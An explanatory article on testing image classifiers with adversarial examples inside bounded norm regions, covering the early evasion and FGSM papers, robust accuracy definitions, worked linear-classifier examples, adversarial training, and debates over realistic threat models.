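# Testing neural network robustness with adversarial inputs in a bounded region around a test point

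## Image classifiers and the discovery of adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "truck". Developers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered, labelled test pictures that it gets right. Since about 2013, researchers have also used a harsher test. They take a picture that the classifier labels correctly (the test point), fix a limited set of altered versions of it (the search region), and look for any version in that set that the classifier mislabels (an adversarial example). Researchers developed this test after discovering, to their surprise, that classifiers with excellent clean accuracy failed on pictures that people could not tell apart from ones the same classifiers labelled correctly.

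### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each holding one brightness value in a greyscale picture or three values (red, green and blue) in a colour picture. Common file formats store each value in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The smallest change the file can record, one pixel step, is then 1/255, or about 0.004. Written in a fixed order, the values form a list x, which represents the picture as a point in pixel space, a space with one dimension for each value. Two pictures that differ slightly in every pixel are nearby points in this space.

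Three datasets supply most of the test points in this field. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single digits. Each is in greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 values, 1,024 each for red, green and blue, as Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. ImageNet has over 14 million labelled photographs, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and an annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Programmers normally shrink these photographs before classifying them. Codewords' *Neural networks are magical* resizes a colour picture to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, for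 GoogLeNet, a network that won in several categories of the 2014 contest.

A classifier is a function f from pixel space to the list of labels. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, set out the usual form for a neural network. It is a chain of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of earlier layers, using adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces one raw score z for each label. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

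p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)], where C is the number of labels.

With three labels and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the classifier returns the first label. Papers often call the highest probability the classifier's "confidence", although the formula doesn't ensure that it matches the real chance of being right. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

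The calculus used to train a classifier can also measure how its output depends on the picture. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of a label's score with respect to the pixels gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value rises. If the entry for a pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005; if the entry is −0.5, the score falls by about the same amount. Together, the entries give the direction in pixel space in which the score rises fastest. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how this can be misused by taking a picture of an aeroplane, computing which direction raises the probability of "cat", and changing the picture slightly in that direction.

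### The size of a change

A perturbation is the difference r between the altered picture and the test point, with one number for each pixel value. To keep perturbations small, a tester needs a measure of size, and the three most common measures can rank two perturbations differently. Suppose a picture has three greyscale pixels, and the perturbation is r = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

| Measure | Rule | Size of (0.03, −0.04, 0) |
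|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values change | 2 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance) | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
| L∞ | Largest single change, ignoring its sign | 0.04 |

L2 and L∞ are norms. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size the same, but researchers call it one anyway. A fourth measure, L1, adds up the absolute values of the changes and gives 0.07 here. A norm ball is the set of all pictures within a fixed distance, the radius ε, of a test point. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight pixel steps at once. An L0 ball of radius 8 lets at most eight values change, but each of them can go all the way from black to white.

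### Three papers, 2013–2014

People were fooling classifiers well before neural networks dominated image recognition. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this detector.

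*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem by using the gradient to choose the changes. It describes an attacker who starts from an item x⁰ that the classifier correctly flags, and looks for the item x with the lowest "malicious" score that is at most d_max away from x⁰. This limit defines a search region of radius d_max around x⁰, so the paper already contains the core of the bounded test.

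Their demonstration used MNIST digits and a linear support vector machine, an older type of classifier that computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values. They trained it on 100 digits to separate 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 that it classified correctly, limiting the total change, measured in L1, to 5,000 grey levels. This is equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from white to black. The classifier labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. They did not try to make the change invisible, since a spammer or malware author does not need it to be.

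On real PDF files, Biggio and colleagues got past linear classifiers almost every time by adding as few as five to ten keywords. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their gradient was close to zero for many files, so a gradient-based search had no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, it found ways past the networks, which shows that a failed search is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

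In the second paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues instead wanted to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest changes to an image that would switch a network's answer, and expected to see altered backgrounds or objects. The changes they found were almost impossible to see.

Szegedy's team took a picture x and a wrong label l, then looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the label l. Biggio's team had instead looked for the most confident error within a fixed distance of the original input.

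Szegedy and colleagues published a set of randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, classified correctly until they altered the images. It then labeled every one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that is the root-mean-square change they define for their MNIST experiments, a typical pixel value moved by less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

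The MNIST experiments show that a perturbation's effect depends heavily on its direction. One small network had a test error of 1.64% and classified all of its training images correctly. Perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058, which is an L2 size of about 1.6, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same images. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network classified about half of them correctly. Testing with random alterations would have made the network seem robust, so the bounded test has to search its region for errors instead of sampling from it.

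Other networks also misclassified some of the altered digits. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of them, and one trained only on the other half misclassified 5.9%. When the researchers scaled up the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size produced error rates below 3%.

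Timing helps explain the attention this received. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, compared with around 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. The contest counts a picture as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the classifier's top five. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls that most researchers had little interest in adversarial examples while mistakes were still normal. He treats the two discoveries as concurrent because, although the Biggio paper came out earlier in 2013, he has an e-mail about Szegedy's work from 2012.

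The best-known picture in the field comes from the third paper. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every value by 0.007 in the direction of its sign:

r = ε · sign(gradient of the loss), with ε = 0.007.

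GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The input has 150,528 values, and the perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.007, an L0 size of up to 150,528 and an L2 size of about 2.7. The L∞ and L2 sizes are in GoogLeNet's input units, in which 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit picture. Goodfellow later wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change affects only the network's 32-bit input numbers and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture in print. On that account, an attacker who could submit only ordinary image files could not have delivered this example, although GoogLeNet does misclassify it when given the 32-bit numbers directly.

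Other results in the paper used visible changes. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, about 64 pixel steps, and justified this by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also tested a defense called adversarial training, which means training a network on the worst inputs that an attack finds in the region around each training image. A network of the same kind, trained on a mixture of clean and altered digits, misclassified 17.9% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 81.4% on those errors.

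### A broad and a narrow meaning

The meaning of "adversarial example" has changed since 2013. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the Szegedy paper, notes that it has no standard definition. He now prefers the broad one OpenAI published in 2017, which covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. Such an input does not have to be a slightly altered version of an original picture. Goodfellow gives the example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a scene he picked because he expected it to confuse a classifier. A leading vision model tagged it only as "material". The input also does not have to cause an error, so researchers can speak of an error rate on adversarial examples.

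Much of the literature uses "adversarial example" in a narrower sense. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) say the term commonly refers to a restricted, often small, perturbation of an input that the model handles correctly. They favour the broad sense for security work, because a real attacker seldom has to start from someone else's image and stay close to it.

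The bounded test starts with a test point that the classifier gets right and a region around it. It uses "adversarial example" in the narrow sense, counting an altered input only if the classifier gets it wrong. Here, an attack is an algorithm that searches the region for such an input, and a certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a stated region. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen how a certificate might work. They calculated, layer by layer, an upper limit on how much a network can magnify a change in its input, and observed that a small enough limit would rule out adversarial examples. The limits they found for AlexNet were large, between about three and eleven times for most layers.

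## Robustness over a region, defined exactly

Take a classifier f, a test point x with label y, and a search region S(x), which is a set of pictures that includes x itself. The classifier is robust at x over this region if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

*Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) states the definition in this form, which works for a region of any shape. Its main example is the L∞ ball. Another is the set of personal records that differ from x only in one sensitive entry, such as gender. A classifier that is robust over that set classifies the person the same way regardless of that entry's value.

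The word "every" makes this condition demanding. Suppose that all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture lie at least eight steps from either end of the 0–255 scale. Within an L∞ ball of radius 8/255, each value has 17 possible settings, so the ball holds 17^3072, or about 10^3780, ordinary 8-bit pictures. If the classifier mislabels even one of them, it isn't robust at x, just as if it had mislabeled nearly all of them.

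### Worst case in the region, average over test points

To score a classifier as a whole, researchers count how often it meets this condition. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the robust error as a probability over labelled pictures:

robust error = P[there is an x′ in S(x) with f(x′) ≠ y].

Robust accuracy is one minus this probability, and testers estimate it as the share of test points at which the classifier is robust. A single error in a region makes the classifier non-robust at that test point, however many other inputs in the region it classifies correctly. The estimate then averages these results across test points. A robust accuracy of 47% means that 53% of the test points have at least one error in their regions.

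This average guarantees nothing about any particular new picture, whose region may lie far from all the tested ones. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) states that robustness in one set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in others. Ideally a tester would check every region that matters, but nobody has a formal description of those regions. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that regions around test inputs serve as an estimate.

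Robust accuracy on the test points carries over to new pictures from the same source. With 1,000 test points and a robust accuracy of 47%, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Robust accuracy on the training pictures is a much worse guide. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network until it classified almost all of its training pictures correctly even under attack. On test pictures, it scored about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave about 90% under attack, with only a small gap between training and test digits.

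Longer training can widen the gap between robust error on training images and on test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust error on CIFAR-10 test images fell at first, then rose as training continued. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust error on the training images keeps falling during this rise, and that the effect is much stronger at an L∞ radius of 8/255 than at 2/255.

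### Correct answers and constant answers

Many papers about proving robustness leave the correct label out of the definition. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for instance, requires only that the classifier give every point in the ball the same label it gives x. If the classifier labels x correctly, this is equivalent to requiring the correct label throughout the ball. But a network that labels a frog as a truck throughout the ball meets only the first requirement. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) distinguishes the two by calling a classifier "robust" if its label is constant in the ball and "astute" if the label is also correct.

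The reported score depends on whether robustness requires a correct answer or only a constant one. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test pictures right, and its answer is constant throughout the region around 60 of the 100, including five that it gets wrong. It scores 60% if the answer only has to be constant, but its robust accuracy is 55%. A classifier that answers "frog" to everything scores 100% for constancy, but its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes, one of them frogs, is 10%.

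A stricter alternative compares each answer with the true label of the altered picture itself. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare f(x′) with:

| An altered input x′ counts as a failure if f(x′) differs from | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier's answer at x | prediction change | nothing beyond the classifier |
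| the label of x | corrupted instance | one label per test point |
| the true label of x′ | error region | the true label of every altered input |

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the true label stays the same throughout the region. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for general use because it alone guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x′. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) also prefer it in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, though they note its disadvantage, which is that it requires knowing the right answers away from the labelled data. With 10^3780 pictures in a region, nobody can label them all, so the bounded test uses the label of x for every picture.

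The drawback of this convenience is that a perfect classifier can fail. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the input is a string of bits and the right answer depends on whether a chosen group of them contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping one bit of the group changes the right answer, so a function that is correct on every string fails at every test point if the region allows even one flip. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that if the region covers the whole input space, the best classifier under this definition always gives the same answer.

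### The distance to the nearest error

A tester can also measure the distance from x to the nearest error, rather than fixing the region in advance. For a chosen norm, this distance is the size of the smallest perturbation r for which f(x + r) ≠ y and x + r is still a valid image. If the classifier is already wrong about x, the distance is zero. Robust accuracy at radius ε is then the share of test points whose distance to the nearest error is greater than ε.

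In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call the plot of this share against ε the robustness–perturbation curve. For five test points with distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, the curve starts at 80%, the clean accuracy, and drops to 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.4, 20% at 0.9 and zero at 1.5. It can never rise, because a larger ball contains every error in a smaller one.

The area under this curve equals the average distance, 0.6 in the example. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure robustness by an average of this kind, but count any change of answer, right or wrong. An average is compact but doesn't show how much the distances vary. A classifier with a distance of 0.6 at every point would have the same average as the one above, but would score 100% at a radius of 0.5, where the one above scores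 40%.

Curves for different classifiers can also cross, so a ranking at one radius may not hold at another. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks, nearly all trained for robustness. At an L2 radius of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network scored 71.1% and another 58.9%, but their order reversed at a larger radius. Over the range of L2 radii they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. These curves come from attacks, which find some error but not necessarily the nearest one, so the true curves may be lower but cannot be higher.

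### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the nearest error exactly, so no search is necessary. Suppose a classifier sorts CIFAR-sized pictures into two classes, +1 and −1. For a picture x, it computes a score w · x + b, where w is a list of 3,072 weights and b is a constant, and it outputs +1 if the score is positive. Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. The test point has label +1 and a score of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, pixel values may go below 0 or above 1.

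Adding a perturbation r to any picture changes its score by w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and the attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible.

In an L∞ ball, each value can move by up to ε independently of the others. Value i lowers the score most by moving ε against the sign of its weight, which reduces the score by ε|w_i|. The total drop is therefore ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Lecture notes from MIT derive the same formula. Goodfellow's team applied this perturbation to the panda, and on a linear classifier that single step is the exact worst case.

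For an L2 ball, we can write w · r as ‖w‖₂ · ‖r‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors w and r. This is lowest when r has length ε and points directly away from w, and the drop is then ε‖w‖₂. In an L1 ball, the absolute changes to the pixels can add up to at most ε. The attacker does best to put the whole change on a pixel whose weight has the largest absolute value, for a drop of ε times the largest |w_i|.

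All of these are cases of one rule. For p of at least 1, the Lp norm of r is (|r₁|^p + |r₂|^p + …)^(1/p), and the L∞ norm is its limit as p grows. Hölder's inequality states that

|w · r| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and for every w some perturbation of each size makes the two sides equal. The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm: L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. Since r can have either sign, it follows that

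largest drop in score = ε‖w‖_q,

distance to the nearest error = score / ‖w‖_q.

The table applies this to the example, using the radii at which Scionis and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 networks.

| Region | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to nearest error | Radius tested | Largest drop in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.44 | 1/61.44 = 0.0163, or 4.15/255 | 8/255 | 1.93 | fails |
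| L2 ball | 0.02 × √3,072 = 1.11 | 1/1.11 = 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.55 | passes |
| L1 ball | 0.02 | 1/0.02 = 50 | 12 | 0.24 | passes |

In the L∞ ball, the score can fall from 1 to −0.93, enough to flip the answer. An attacker who must submit an ordinary 8-bit file would need to change pixel values by five whole steps, because four steps lower the score by only 0.96, leaving it above zero.

The same classifier passes one test and fails another at the same point because neither ball contains the other. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of L2 size 1.74, far outside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Changing a single value by 127/255 stays within that L2 ball but falls outside the L∞ ball. Passing the L2 test at 0.5 guarantees robustness in an L∞ ball only up to a radius of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255.

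Which of two neural networks is more robust can also depend on the region. Scionis and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network, trained against L2 perturbations, with a robust accuracy of 70.3% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 29.6% at an L∞ radius of 8/255. A network from the same source, trained against L∞ perturbations, scores 59.3% and 51.0% on the same two regions.

### Training for the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the definition of robustness into a goal for training:

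min over weights θ of E[ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ].

S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the loss, and E is the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation in S can cause on a particular picture with the weights fixed. An attack searches for the perturbation that causes it. Because the maximum is taken before the average, each picture gets its own worst perturbation. The outer minimum corresponds to training, which adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. In practice, this is adversarial training, done on one small batch of pictures at a time.

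If the loss were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expression inside the outer minimum would be exactly the robust error. That loss has no useful gradient, so training usually uses the cross-entropy loss, −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If this loss stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) everywhere in a region, the correct label's probability is always above one half, so the classifier is robust there.

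Mądry and colleagues value the objective for this kind of guarantee, which covers every allowed attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Because the objective is an average, a low value limits how many pictures the classifier can fail on without ruling out all failures. An average worst-case loss of 0.069, for example, would mean the classifier fails on at most 10% of the pictures. The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum, because a weak attack makes the loss look smaller than it is.

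A standard two-class loss for the linear classifier is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score multiplied by the label. The test point has m = 1 and a loss of 0.31. In the L∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation lowers m to m − ε‖w‖₁ = −0.93, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. This raises the loss to 1.26, which is the value of the inner maximum. Ordinary training would change the weights relatively little for this image because its unperturbed loss is already low. To reduce the worst-case loss, min-max training has to raise m or reduce ‖w‖₁.

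### Random noise

An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 with randomly chosen signs is as large as the worst one, but it hardly changes the linear classifier's score. Each input value changes the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, in either direction. The 3,072 changes would add up to 1.93 if they all had the same sign, but random signs mostly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.0006 × √3,072, or about 0.035. Flipping the answer would take a shift of nearly 29 standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in 10^179.

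Robustness to noise therefore needs its own definition. Fawzi and colleagues measure it by the largest L2 size of random perturbation that changes the answer no more than a set fraction of the time. For linear classifiers, they prove that this size is larger than the distance to the nearest change of answer by a factor that grows like √d, where d is the number of pixel values. With 3,072 values and the set fraction at 1%, the factor is between 17 and 38. In the worked example it is about 24. Moving every value up or down at random would take about 99 pixel steps per value to flip the answer 1% of the time, compared with 4.15 steps for the worst perturbation.

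They also measured the gap on MNIST, using classifiers that separate 4s from 5s and images scaled to an L2 length of 1. A linear classifier with a test error of 7% tolerated random noise of size 0.97 on average, while a chosen perturbation of size 0.08 was enough to change its answer. For comparison, the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of the other digit was 0.72.

The gap between random and worst-case noise depends on how evenly the classifier weights the pixels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to other norms and to networks whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, is nearly flat close to the test point. For L∞ noise, the factor is of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is √d when all weights have the same size and 1 when the classifier uses a single pixel. With a single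 pixel, noise can't cancel across pixels, so random noise is nearly as harmful as the worst case.

### Lipschitz bounds and robustness everywhere

The limits that Szegedy's team calculated for AlexNet's layers are Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz bound on a classifier's score is a number K such that the scores of any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. If the score at a test point is s, any input that changes the answer is at least s/K away. For a linear classifier, the smallest such K is the dual norm of the weights, and the distance to the nearest change of answer is exactly s/K.

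For a neural network, K has to cover the steepest change in the scores anywhere in the input space, so K can be huge even if the scores are almost flat near the test point and the classifier is robust there. A small K doesn't show that a classifier is robust either, because dividing every score by 100 also divides K by 100 without changing any answer. Only the ratio of the score to K gives information about robustness, as a lower limit on the distance from the test point to the nearest input that gets a different answer.

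No useful classifier can be robust, in the sense defined above, at every possible input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) observes that if a classifier gives more than one answer, some inputs lie right next to a decision boundary. In the linear example, a change of at most 8/255 can alter the answer for any picture with a score between −1.93 and 1.93.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* avoids this problem by letting the classifier decline to answer. It requires that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels, where declining does not count as a label. The linear classifier could meet this condition at ε = 8/255 by declining whenever its score is within 0.97 of zero. It would still answer +1 at the test point, but it would decline at the worst perturbation, where the score is −0.93, instead of giving the wrong label.

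Checking a network over all inputs is much harder than checking it around one point, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Global checking also includes inputs that few users care about. For example, the property studied in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* covers meaningless noise as well as recognisable pictures.

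## Why the search is bounded

A search region leaves out almost all of pixel space. A classifier can be robust at every test point and still mislabel a tilted photograph, a drawing, or any other picture outside the regions. Researchers give four reasons for accepting this limit. First, pictures very close to a test point keep its label, so nobody has to judge them one by one. Second, without a limit, an attacker could submit a picture of something else. Third, a fixed region gives every researcher the same precise problem. Fourth, a classifier that fails on tiny changes will probably fail against attackers who can make larger ones, so passing the test is necessary for security but not sufficient.

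In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues objected that they could find no attacker who has to stay inside a bounded region around a test point. One of those colleagues, Ian Goodfellow, had helped establish this way of testing robustness.

### Labels for altered pictures

Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a way to apply the test point's label to nearby points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that a change that is small under the chosen measure doesn't alter the true class. The assumption can fail if the radius is too large, but where it holds, a computer can check any prediction the network makes within the ball against the test point's label.

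Attacks try so many pictures that the network's answers have to be marked automatically. To find out how high the loss could rise inside a region, Mądry and colleagues ran an attack from 100,000 random starting points around each test image they studied, and each run moved through a series of altered pictures. Adversarial training also uses huge numbers of them.

Points in the region can be given the test point's label only if the region is limited. Otherwise, an attacker could start from a photograph of a frog, submit a photograph of a truck, and count the answer "truck" as an error. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), restricts the perturbation for this reason and adds that the right restriction depends on the problem. Robustness to altered pictures would not stop the less restricted attackers that Carlini and colleagues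 mention, who could corrupt the classifier's stored weights or the software that feeds it pictures.

A test without a region is possible if people label the attacker's pictures. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a test as a contest. Entrants would submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers, with full access to the code and weights, could submit any picture. An attacker would win if the classifier answered "bicycle" for a picture that every human judge agreed clearly showed a bird, or the reverse. Pictures that the judges found ambiguous would not count. To stop classifiers from abstaining on everything, the organisers would require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

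This takes far more work than a bounded test. The organisers chose two classes that people can reliably tell apart, capped each team at ten attacks a day because people had to check them, and let defenders appeal against the judges' verdicts. The main prize would go to the first classifier to withstand attacks for 90 days. Such a contest can expose errors that a bounded search would miss, but it doesn't produce a robust accuracy that researchers can compare across classifiers, and can't supply labels on the scale that adversarial training needs.

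An attacker who can change the input without limit makes the test trivial only if the tester keeps using the test point's label. This is a good reason to choose a region in which the correct label stays the same, but not a reason to prefer a norm ball over, for example, a set of slightly rotated copies of the test point.

### Claims that others can refute

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A developer who claims only that a classifier resists "small" changes can dismiss any successful attack as too large. If the claim covers all changes, anyone can refute it by replacing the test image with a photograph of something else, such as a truck. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a claim of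 robustness at an L2 radius of 1.5, which any error within that distance would refute. An error outside that region would be worth knowing about but would not refute the claim.

In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that a number of early papers either never defined "close" or used strange distance functions. He thinks his 2017 paper helped make norms the standard choice because its attack worked with all the common norms.

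Gilmer and colleagues view the same history less favourably, counting 18 proposed defences that turned out to be less robust than reported. They attribute much of this to the difficulty of measuring robustness. Finding the worst input in a region is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so a classifier can look robust only because the attack got stuck. They suggest a more reliable test, using whole families of transformations held back from training, although they concede that this won't stop a clever attacker.

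The failures can also count in favour of a fixed region, because it let other researchers attack the same classifiers under the same limits and show that the 18 reported results were wrong. If the claims had been vaguer, researchers could have argued about whether the attacks were fair.

### Uncertainty sets

The practice of fixing a set and preparing for its worst member is much older than adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trace their min-max objective back to the statistician Abraham Wald and to robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions which remain acceptable when some of the numbers behind them are uncertain. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) dates the first published study to 1973, although most of the field's development came much later. In simplified notation, the general problem in the survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis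 (2010), *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, is

minimise cost(z) subject to g(z, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U.

Here z is the decision, u is the numbers the planner doesn't know exactly, and U is the uncertainty set. The condition g(z, u) ≤ 0 means that the decision is acceptable when the unknown numbers turn out to be u. In adversarial training, z is the network's weights, u is the perturbation, and U is the search region.

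Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate the method with an investor who spreads money over ten assets and wants a high expected return with a small chance of a loss. In one of their uncertainty sets, each asset's return can fall from its expected value to a stated minimum, but a limit, Γ, applies to the falls in total. With Γ = 2, two assets can fall to their minimums, or four can fall halfway. A larger set generally lowers both the chance of a loss and the expected return. Choosing the radius of a norm ball involves a similar tradeoff, because a larger ball protects against more perturbations but makes the classifier harder to train.

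Planners can describe uncertainty with a set instead of probabilities, either because they sometimes have no reliable probabilities or because a well-chosen set can make the problem much easier to solve. In one portfolio example, a laptop solved 600 set-based problems in just under ten minutes, while eight problems based on the exact probabilities took about 5.2 hours.

Both reasons apply to classifiers, the second only in part. An attacker picks the worst perturbation, so knowing how likely each perturbation is to occur by chance would not help. For a linear classifier, a norm ball reduces the worst case to a short formula. Researchers used this kind of mathematics before deep learning. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) cites robust classifiers from 2002 onwards that used box-type uncertainty sets. It proves that the standard support vector machine, whose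 training penalises large weights, is a special case of a robust classifier. Neural networks have no such formula, so their worst case within a norm ball is well defined but hard to compute.

In robust optimisation, the user chooses the uncertainty set. An investor can base it on past returns, as Bertsimas and colleagues did with 300 months of data. A tester of image classifiers rarely has a comparable record of what attackers do.

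### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture from the dataset and can change it only within a small norm ball. Many of these papers gave security as a justification. To check it, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit and looked for realistic cases of each kind.

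| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that would seem real to a person | Wearing a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras and guards |
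| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the required content | Sending spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service in which the attacker's changes had to be indistinguishable. Subtle changes can help the attacker, such as by delaying discovery, but if they fail, the attacker can make visible changes or start from another picture. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a wide border.

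Supporters of the test concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it as a well-defined exercise. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had already described this kind of robustness as a stepping stone and named better measures of visual similarity as a goal for future research. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter call the choice of allowed perturbations an important question but set it aside, because classifiers have to cope with small norm-bounded changes in any case. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues add that nobody can formalise what it means for two inputs to have the same meaning. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that some of the best measures of similar content rely on neural networks, whose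 robustness is itself in question.

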